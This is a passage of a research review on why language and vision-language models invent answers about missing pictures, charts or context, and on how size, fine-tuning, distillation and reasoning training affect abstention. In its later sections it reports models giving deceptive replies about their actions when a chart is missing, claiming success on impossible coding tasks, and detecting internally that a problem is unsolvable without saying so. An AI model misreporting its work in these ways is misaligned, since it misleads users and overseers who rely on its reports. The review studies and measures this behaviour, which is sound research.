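*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a November 2026 study, also used a sparse autoencoder. It found features for the language of refusal, including hedges, apologies and polite official phrasing, but none that marked an invented answer. We would expect this if models invent answers by default when nothing triggers a refusal. The evidence is weak, though, because a sparse autoencoder can miss features that the model has.

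The account is slightly at odds with the findings of Nguyen and colleagues. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal is the default and recognising a name switches it off, whereas in the ten smaller models the pressure to answer builds up first and the correction comes late. The models and questions were different, and both descriptions could be true if recognising a name is one source of the early pressure.

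A famous map might trigger the same mechanism, though none of these studies tested this. The Tube map and the Central line are both familiar, so a question about them could suppress a refusal even when the map is missing, and the model would usually get the colour right. France is just as familiar, but recognising it doesn't help the model work out its colour on a particular map. If familiarity suppresses refusals, a model should name a colour for France more readily than for an invented country on the same missing map, although it has no good basis for either answer. If the suppression depends instead on the strength of the model's prior about the colour, the model should treat France and the invented country similarly and answer more readily only for the Central line.

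Familiar names can't explain every case. Gemini-3-Pro made up a number plate without being given any name to recognise. In Vohra's test, Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma from a description of a 65-year-old white man that didn't name anyone the model could have recognised. The refusals in the studies of known entities also concerned facts that the model had not learned. Declining to answer because a map is missing may depend on a different mechanism, since a model can have learned all about the Underground and still not have been given the map.

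## Do smaller models do it more than larger ones?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the common belief that smaller models invent more answers about missing pictures, at least for text-only models. Such a test would give models of several sizes from one family a passage that mentions a missing map or chart, ask about it, and count the invented answers. For vision-language models, the closest tests supply a black image or the wrong image. The remaining evidence is conflicting, and comes from charts and videos that lack a particular detail and from text questions that have no answer.

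Asadi and colleagues tested the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on Phantom-0, the question set that comes with no images, but they didn't test the companies' smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku. The Phantom-0 results therefore don't show whether smaller models invent answers more often than larger ones.

### One family at three sizes

Ahmed and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They put the same 1,000 questions to versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They asked each question with a black image, with a wrong image of the same kind, and with a wrong image of another kind. The table shows how often each model's replies counted as mirages. The image-aware judge produced all the figures except those in the last row.

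| Image supplied | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 49.0% | 36.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | 37.5% | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Wrong, another kind | 23.7% | about 28% | about 18% |
| All three | 45.0% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| All three, text-only judge | 74.9% | 67.9% | 61.6% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others, because each kind of image makes up a third of the total.)

The larger versions invented answers less often overall, and with 3,000 replies from each model, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. About three-quarters of the drop between 7B and 72B came from black images, the condition most like a missing picture, where the rate halved. With wrong images, the 32B model did slightly worse than the 7B model. These figures suggest that a 32B model would be more likely than a 7B model to flag a black image received in place of a political map of Europe, but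 no more likely to flag a rainfall map.

Greater accuracy can't explain the whole fall in mirage rates. The 32B and 72B models each got 61% of the questions right with the proper images, yet their mirage rates differed by more than ten points. Errors by the judges could also affect the comparison, because people checked the judges' verdicts only for the 7B model and retrained versions of it.

The difference between sizes also disappeared after Ahmed and colleagues trained all three models to decline questions about blank and wrong images. The mirage rates fell to 9%, 11% and 10%. The larger models declined fewer questions about proper images (6.5% at 32B and 4.6% at 72B, against an average of 15% at 7B). That advantage is uncertain because the 7B model's rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs, and the larger models had only one run each.

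The prompt can also hide the effect of size. When Miah and colleagues instructed models to give bare answers, all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL had mirage rates of at least 95%, which left almost no room for a difference to show.

Miah and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank before answering, and to decline to answer unless it was related. The 7B model now accepted only about 10% of the unrelated or blank images, compared with 18% for the 32B model and 13% for the 72B model.

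The 7B model may have been too cautious. It misclassified 14.9% of all samples, but mirages account for only 7.2 percentage points of that. The other 7.7 points came from confusing blank images with unrelated ones or rejecting proper images. If all of these remaining errors were rejections of proper images, the model rejected 31% of the proper images. The same calculation gives at most 6% for each of the larger models.

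Some of the smallest models in the study did badly even when told to check the image. BLIP2-OPT-2.7B missed every bad image, and Gemma3-4B missed 81%. But the larger Llama-3.2-11B-Vision missed 79%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than GPT-5.4, which missed 24%.

### Ten models of similar size

Ahmed and colleagues put the same questions to ten models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, before any retraining. These are their mirage rates on blank and wrong images, according to the image-aware judge:

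| Model | Parameters | Mirage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | 45.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 7B | 49.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7B | 69.9% |
| Aya-Vision | 8B | 68.1% |
| InternVL3 | 8B | 70.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 8B | 76.0% |
| Idefics3 | 8B | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 11B | 70.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 12B | 60.3% |
| Pixtral | 12B | 70.4% |

The seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters average 66.8%, and the three larger ones average 67.1%. The models are too similar in size for these averages to reveal much about its effect, but the table does show how much other differences matter. Rates among the seven smaller models span 43 points. Qwen2-VL and its successor Qwen2.5-VL differ by 25 points at 7 billion parameters, more than the 17 points between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Newer models aren't always better, since InternVL3.5 invented answers slightly more often than InternVL3.

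Inferring an effect of size from models of different families is risky. In Hong and Quan's test with black images, a 32B model had the lowest rate of invented answers and a 4B model had the highest, but Pixtral-12B, three times the size of the 4B model, did nearly as badly.

Results were also mixed on the uncoloured drawings that Nemitz and colleagues used. Claude Haiku did worse than the larger Claude Opus, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both invented colours.

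### Charts and videos that lack the answer

Other tests give several model families a real picture that lacks the information needed to answer. *ChartHal* includes 344 questions about data missing from a chart. GPT-4o graded the replies and gave credit only to those with no hallucination. The last column gives the scores for ordinary questions that the charts do answer.

| Model | Missing data | Ordinary questions |
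|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 69.8% | 50.6% |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 11.3% | 34.7% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 6.4% | 41.8% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 21.8% | 43.5% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 16.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 30.8% | 67.8% |

In all three families, the largest model did best on missing data, but scores did not rise steadily with size. InternVL2.5 got worse between 4B and 8B. Qwen2.5-VL scored about the same at 7B and 32B, then gained 44 points at 72B. Its score on ordinary questions rose by only six points between 32B and 72B, so it became much better at recognising missing data but only slightly better at reading charts.

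GPT-5-mini shows the opposite pattern. It had the highest score in the table on ordinary questions, 12 points above GPT-5, but only about half of GPT-5's score on missing data. A developer who compared the two models only on ordinary charts would therefore have chosen the one that invents more answers.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested models on embodied question answering, in which a model answers questions as if it were a robot in someone's home. In one example, a person asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot hasn't been in the bathroom but answers that the floor is dry.

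For most of the study, the models answered questions using recorded video of real interiors. The researchers wrote 1,636 questions that could not be answered from the video and paired them with 1,636 that could. Some of the unanswerable questions asked for information that was not visible, such as who put a vase on a table. Others contained a false assumption, asked for an opinion, required the robot to open something, or were unclear about which object they referred to.

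Wu and colleagues measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, and precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. There were as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, so recall and precision also determine how often a model declined answerable questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL, including the recall of its "thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

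| Qwen3-VL | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 24% | 12% | 26% |
| 4B | 28% | 7% | 27% |
| 8B | 34% | 7% | 27% |
| 32B | 31% | 4% | 22% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are better at abstaining. That holds for the standard versions up to 8B, but the 32B model declined slightly fewer of the unanswerable questions than the 8B model. Among the thinking versions, the largest declined the fewest. The benefit of size is clearer when the comparison includes answerable questions. The 2B model was twice as likely to decline an unanswerable question as an answerable one, while the standard 32B model was about seven times as likely.

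The pattern did not hold across model families. Qwen3-VL-4B declined 27% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 29%, but GPT-5 declined 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models at 43%, while people declined 91%. The questions most like one about a missing map were those about information that was not visible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 83% of these and GPT-5 declined 52%. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences more to a model's design and training than to its number of parameters.

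### Text questions without an answer

The broadest comparison of text-only models found that size had almost no effect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. In one, a dog's owner gives the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on a false assumption, ask about something nobody knows, or depend on events after the model's training.

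The researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, along with the 70B version of Llama 3.3. Averaged over all 20 sets, the larger models declined barely more of the unanswerable questions than the 8B model. The 8B model also came fairly close to GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Some of these questions resemble a passage with a missing map. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the sets by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question, so the question refers to information that is no longer there. They also counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or added a caveat. This definition suits the missing-map problem because it would count "I can't see the map, but the Central line is normally red" as an abstention.

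An average over 20 sets could hide opposite effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the link between ability and abstention varied with the type of question. On mathematics problems with missing information, models that gave more correct answers also abstained more appropriately. On questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models abstained less.

The judge, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with people on 88% of a sample of replies. Errors at that rate could hide a small difference between model sizes, but probably not a large one.

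The commit-abstain study doesn't help much with size, since its ten models came from several families.

An older result suggests the opposite of the common belief that smaller models invent more. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked Pythia models to complete numbered lists of 25 facts about people and things that don't exist, such as manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, a name the researchers made up. Models with fewer than one billion parameters invented about 15% of the items, and larger ones invented more than 30%. None of the models ever abstained.

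The small models scored fewer inventions because they tended to get stuck repeating an item they had already written, and the scoring counted only its first appearance as an invention. A model that wrote the same false title 25 times would score one invention and 24 repetitions, so the lower counts do not reflect greater honesty. The models were also set to output the most likely token at every step, which encourages repetition, and these Pythia models had no post-training.

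The eight sizes of Pythia learned from the same data in the same way, so the study isolates the effect of size unusually well. It shows that a model can have a low rate of invention because it fails to produce a proper answer at all. It does not show that a small model would invent fewer answers about missing pictures, because a question about the colour of France needs only one word, which leaves the model no opportunity to repeat itself.

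### Knowing more and guessing less

Larger models usually know more facts, so they often make fewer errors even if they are just as willing to guess. OpenAI's 2025 results for SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions, can be used to separate knowledge from willingness to guess. The table's fourth and fifth columns are calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right |
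|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

GPT-5-thinking has the highest accuracy of the three and the fewest errors per attempt. GPT-5-thinking-mini gives the fewest wrong answers overall because it declines to answer about half the questions. o4-mini gives far more wrong answers than GPT-5-thinking-mini, the other small model, as it does in the later test by Kalai and colleagues.

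The last column is the most relevant to missing pictures. When GPT-5-thinking didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 89% of the time, compared with 33% for the mini version. By this measure, the larger model was much more likely to guess. The comparison is imperfect because the two models failed on different questions, and GPT-5-thinking may have learned part of the answer to more of the questions it got wrong.

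The measure that matters depends on which map is missing. A larger model is more likely to have learned that the Central line is red, so it will give fewer wrong answers about the Underground map, whether or not it points out that the map is missing. A test that scored only wrong colours would therefore make larger models look more likely to point this out than they are. Extra knowledge hardly reduces wrong answers about the map of France.

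The SimpleQA results can't show how these models handle pictures. On the charts with missing data, GPT-5 did better than GPT-5-mini, which invented more, so a model that is cautious about facts is evidently not always cautious when reading charts. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of any of these models, and o4-mini is also from an earlier generation than the other two.

### How much is due to size?

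Even comparing models within one family doesn't isolate the effect of size. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) notes that models released under the same name may also differ in their training data, their post-training, and the component that processes images. One of these differences, rather than size, may explain why the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL did so well on missing chart data.

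Saxena and colleagues also show that smaller models beat larger ones often enough that one or two such reversals are weak evidence. They gave 19 models from four families ordinary questions with the proper images, and compared every pair within each family on each type of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model won by at least five questions. On one set of jigsaw puzzles, the 4B version of Qwen3-VL beat the 32B version by 22 points. Some of the 375 are probably flukes, since the researchers selected them by the size of the gap and only about a third pass a standard significance test individually. The dip in InternVL2.5's score between 4B and 8B could be a similar irregularity.

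A clean test would require training models of several sizes on the same data, giving them the same post-training, and then asking them about missing pictures. The Pythia models come in several sizes trained on the same data, but the base models have had no post-training and can't take images.

The common belief that smaller models invent more has some support for vision-language models. Within a family, the largest version usually invents less than the smallest when the image is blank or lacks the answer, though the models in between don't always fall in order. For text-only models, the best available comparison gives little reason to expect any difference. Size isn't a good way to choose either kind of model, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ more in how often they invent answers than a 7B and a 72B model from the same family.

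## What about a small model could make it worse?

In some model families, the largest model invents less than the smallest. The cause could be the extra parameters or something that tends to come with them. A small model might process a passage less thoroughly, or be worse at detecting when it lacks information. Its developers may also have trained it on a larger model's answers, given it less post-training, or set it to reason less before answering.

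### Reading for what isn't there

When a passage says what colour France is on a map, a model only needs to find that sentence to answer a question about it. To recognise that the colour is missing, the model has to check the whole passage against the question, which could be harder for a small model.

The usual test is SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018. In an earlier version, a phrase in the accompanying passage answered each question. SQuAD 2.0 added 50,000 questions that the passages don't answer. Small models still do badly on it, as the commit-abstain study shows.

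Even those results may overstate how well the models do. *RefusalBench* (2025) warns that models can memorise a fixed set of questions, and *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) cites an analysis that found clues, such as false premises, that gave away many of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) avoids the second problem by deleting a single example from a solvable language puzzle, so that each unsolvable puzzle has a solvable version to compare it with. A similar test for maps would ask what colour France is, with and without the one sentence that gives the answer.

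Another test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), gave models a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, followed by a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its listed lines that were really missing.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
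|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 32.1 | 57.7 | 31.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.0 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 18.5 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

GPT-4.1 beat its smaller version on all three tasks, which supports the hypothesis that smaller models do worse. But the 32B model beat a model from the same developer with seven times as many parameters, so size is not the main influence.

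Models of every size were much better at spotting additions than deletions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, GPT-4.1-mini scored about 99.5. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to look up relevant positions in its input. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no position to look up. Consistent with this, putting a placeholder such as "missing line" at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average.

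Unlike in this test, a model reading a passage with a missing map has no complete copy to compare it with. The only sign of the map may be a phrase like "the map below", which doesn't show that the map is missing. The placeholder result suggests that software that drops a map should leave a note in its place.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) sorted questions by whether the accompanying text contained enough information to answer them. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often invented an answer or abstained even when the text was sufficient, so poor reading can lead a small model to make either mistake. Larger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Reading well therefore does not ensure that a large model will decline to answer when information is missing.

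### Knowing what it knows

A model with a poor sense of its own knowledge might answer when it should decline. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied this in four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer many trivia questions 30 times each, then trained it to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

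The larger models' predictions were more accurate and carried over better to arithmetic, programming and story completion, which the researchers had left out of this training. But even the 52B model's predictions were unreliable on some of these tasks. On story completion, its estimates were uniformly low.

The predictions could reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it got right, but only slightly (46% against 41% for one, and 48% against 41% for the other). The models had apparently learned mostly about the questions rather than about themselves.

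P(IK) also changed with the text a model was given, which matters more for a missing map. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model gave an estimate of 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. In a separate test with mathematics problems, hints that belonged to other problems lowered the estimate. A large model's estimate can therefore reflect, to some extent, whether a text helps with a question, even if the model was trained to make this estimate only on questions without texts.

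Later work found that training can outweigh size. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) found that larger models were better at recognising questions with no definite answer. But Vicuna-13B, which had been trained on examples of requests and replies (instruction tuning), beat LLaMA-65B, which had not.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model can sometimes identify its limits more easily than a large one. If someone asks a question in Māori, a model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. They also point out that a program needs no knowledge to match its confidence to its accuracy. In their formal setting, one that gave every possible text the same probability would match them perfectly, though its output would be nonsense.

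Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem when models judged their own computer programs. The small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could score well just by rejecting nearly all of them.

The Māori argument shows only what a small model could do. A model trained only on answers may still give a wrong one in Māori. The argument also fits some missing maps better than others. A small model that has never learned the Tube map's colours has little reason to name one for the Central line. But models of every size are trained on a great deal of text about France, and none can tell what colour it is on a map they haven't seen. The question is as familiar to a 3B model as to a 300B one, so the small model's ignorance gives it no advantage.

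### Training on facts the model lacks

Developers commonly teach a model to answer questions by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. The answers in these examples often come from people or larger models, and may contain facts the model being trained doesn't know. For example, an answer might give John Smith's birthday when the date was nowhere in the model's earlier training. The model can then reduce its loss only by memorising the date or by learning to produce a plausible one.

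In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the model each question repeatedly and classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, keeping the number of examples the same.

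The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. With longer training, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. A copy trained to completion on unknown facts alone correctly answered 56% of questions of the kind that the original model had consistently got right, compared with 98% for a copy trained on well-known facts.

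In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the 1.5B model, accuracy on facts it had known before fine-tuning fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. That accuracy held steady when the training set contained only known facts.

They then tested whether the model was learning to answer whatever it was asked, running out of room for facts, or confusing new facts with similar old ones. They taught it which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random codes. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most four for a million places with codes. Both sets gave it the same practice in answering and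 the same number of facts to store, so confusion between similar names is the best explanation.

This is evidence against the idea that models forget mainly because they develop a habit of answering. It doesn't rule out such a habit, since the test used only questions that the model had been able to answer. A model could keep everything it knew and still become more willing to guess about a missing map.

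Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested for the habit more directly. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions:

| Training answers | Response to unfamiliar new questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
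| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" about as often as for familiar questions |

Kang and colleagues propose that a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns what kind of answer they usually have. It then gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question. The result supports the idea that a model trained on answers it couldn't have known will learn to guess.

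The same thing happens with ordinary training conversations. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 of them. They also used a larger model to split each sample reply into claims and test the 4B model on them before fine-tuning. The 4B model could not reliably recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge, so the researchers removed those claims and trained a second copy on the rewritten replies.

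When asked for 500 short biographies, the copy trained on the original replies declined four times, and the copy trained on the rewritten ones declined 252 times. In the biographies they did write, Wikipedia supported 36% of the first copy's claims and 56% of the second's. But the second copy made half as many supported claims, and on a different test it also declined to describe some well-known subjects. Some of the rewritten replies were refusals, which may account for part of the change. However, in another experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the data and again found that unknown claims led to hallucination.

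A smaller model usually stores less knowledge, so the same training replies should contain more information that it lacks. This could make small models more likely to guess, although none of these experiments compared model sizes.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation can create the same mismatch, because the larger model (the teacher) has information that the smaller one (the student) lacks, which may include a picture. If the teacher is given a map and correctly writes "France is blue", a text-only student trained on that answer is trained to describe a picture it can't see. The text-only 3B radiology model was trained on answers about X-rays it never received, though those answers came from a benchmark rather than a teacher.

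A student can also match its teacher's accuracy without learning when to decline to answer. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers seldom check for this because they judge students mainly by scores on the primary task. Wang bases this argument on a review of earlier studies, not a new measurement of abstention.

Several studies have found more hallucination after distillation. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, did considerably worse on three hallucination benchmarks. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that student models answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards. On questions that needed factual knowledge, the usual fault was overconfidence passed on by the teacher model. Because the analysis started from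 students that had got worse, it doesn't show how often this happens.

Another study, however, found no sign that learning from a larger model did harm. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from its manual. The first learned from examples written by the larger GPT-4o, the second from examples written by Llama-3-8B itself. Human judges found invented information in nine of 100 replies from the first copy and seven from the second, compared with 13 from the original model. The first copy appropriately said "I don't know" 22 times and the second 26 times. The differences between the two copies are too small to show that either teacher was better.

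This may be because GPT-4o wrote its answers from passages in the manual that the student also received, so the student did not have to produce facts it lacked. The harm Kang and colleagues found depends on the model being unable to work out the training answers.

The amount of the teacher's uncertainty that is passed on to the student may also matter. Suppose the teacher gives a 40% probability that France is blue and a 25% probability that it is green. A student trained only on the sentence "France is blue" gets no information about that uncertainty. In soft-label distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) found that this mostly reduced hallucination in students with 350 million to 1 billion parameters. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which used distillation during text prediction, found that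 most students that improved also became less confident. By contrast, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that standard distillation makes an individual student too certain, even though students trained separately still differ considerably.

*Hide to See* (2026) distilled an 8B version of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images, into a 2B version. The 2B model's accuracy on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, barely changed (88.5% before distillation and 88.7% after). But the 2B model could see the pictures, so this result doesn't show what happens when a small model learns from descriptions of images it can't see.

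### Less post-training, less reasoning

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, so a small model that gets less of it might invent more answers. The best evidence on each stage of post-training comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these copies with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B they were made from. Training on sample conversations, and then on pairs of replies labelled better and worse, made the model abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question.

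The exception was questions with missing context, which are the closest to a question about a missing map. The post-trained model abstained on these less often than the base model did, and the sharpest drop came from training on the sample conversations. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those conversations included few cases of missing context. More post-training of this kind would therefore not help a small model notice a missing map.

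The last stage of training rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, mostly in mathematics. This made the model abstain less often, as did training models to write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers compared two reasoning models (32 and 70 billion parameters) with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. They often made up the missing information.

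A higher limit on reasoning didn't make the 32B model abstain more often either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Doubt appeared more often in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it.

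Reasoning seems to help a little with finding a gap. In the missing-lines test, it raised scores by 7.9% on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens per question. A small model that answers immediately may therefore miss a gap it could have found, though a model that reasons for longer may still answer after finding the gap.

Studies still disagree about how reasoning training affects hallucination in general. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models gave more correct answers to factual questions after training on examples of reasoning followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward), but tended to give fewer after only one of these steps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites other work where reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on examples. Accuracy is also a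 poor measure of how willing a model is to decline to answer.

### Size itself, or the way small models are made?

The evidence that size itself matters is strongest for self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested four models from one series, so differences in training probably don't explain why the larger ones did better. But they measured how well a model could learn to predict its own success, not how readily it declines to answer. Noticing what is missing from a text may also depend on size, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the training of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini differed, so training could explain the gap between them.

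The effect of training can also depend on a model's size. Fine-tuning a small and a large model on the same replies trains the small one to state more facts that it hasn't already learned. Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account also suggests that new facts are less likely to disturb old ones if a model represents each subject with a longer list of numbers, as larger models usually do. Their experiments varied how similar the facts were, but not the length of the list.

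Small models can differ from larger ones in training as well as size. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* lists the lightweight Qwen3 models among those that learned to reason only through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's examples. If the larger versions went through more stages, comparing the sizes would also compare two kinds of training. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) makes a similar objection to comparisons of reasoning models, in which the data, rewards and training method all change together.

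The effects of post-training aren't limited to small models. Kirichenko and colleagues saw consistent results in the 70B version of Tülu 3, and both of their reasoning models were large. The 70B one was a distilled model, a Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. If a 3B model has been through the same kind of training, its tendency to invent a colour for France may have little to do with its size.

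## What makes a model say that the picture is missing?

A developer can train a model to report missing pictures by giving it requests that lack them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such training for GPT-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. It also rewarded the model for admitting this when a coding task was impossible or a web-browsing tool returned errors. Earlier reasoning models had often made up answers or claimed success in these situations.

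To test the result, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. It then counted deceptive replies, defined as those that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. The table compares GPT-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. The last two rows come from benchmarks of text questions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies when the chart is missing | 87% | 9% |
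| Deceptive replies when browsing tools fail | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies to coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions declined (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |
| Wrong answers to factual questions (SimpleQA) | 46% | 40% |

GPT-5-thinking also differed from o3 in being trained to make fewer factual errors and to flatter users less, and OpenAI did not report results for a version without the missing-content training. But that training seems to have mattered, because deception fell most in situations like the ones the model had practised, while its tendency to guess at facts hardly changed. When o3 didn't answer a SimpleQA question correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer, and GPT-5-thinking still did so 89% of the time. A general increase in caution should have lowered that figure more.

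The 9% rate is also far below the average of more than 60% for 12 models, including GPT-5, on Phantom-0, the question set without images. That average is not GPT-5's own rate, and the two tests count different things. OpenAI's test also closely resembles GPT-5's training, whereas Phantom-0's questions cover subjects as varied as X-rays, number plates and the night sky. GPT-5 may have learned to notice a missing chart more reliably than a missing X-ray.

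### Later OpenAI models

Four months later, OpenAI repeated the chart test on GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results separately for questions with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and questions with lenient ones.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

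OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following instructions more strictly. If a user asks for an integer and nothing else, the model can't both obey and report that the chart is missing. GPT-5.4 almost always failed when Miah and colleagues demanded bare answers, which fits this explanation. But the rate also rose by 20 points when the requirements were lenient. GPT-5.1 did equally well with both kinds of question, so a strict format does not force a model to invent an answer.

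Over the same period, the share of deceptive replies in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A developer who tracked only that figure would have concluded that the newer model was more honest, although it had become much worse at saying when a chart was missing.

Software that needs an integer could also accept a code for "image missing". That helps only if the software acts on the code, because a model may report the missing image and still fill in an answer, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on Vohra's form.

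OpenAI's later checks are less informative about missing images. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 wrote a new final reply to real conversations with GPT-5.2, and OpenAI checked the replies for deception. Forgotten attachments are probably rare in those conversations. On health questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing.

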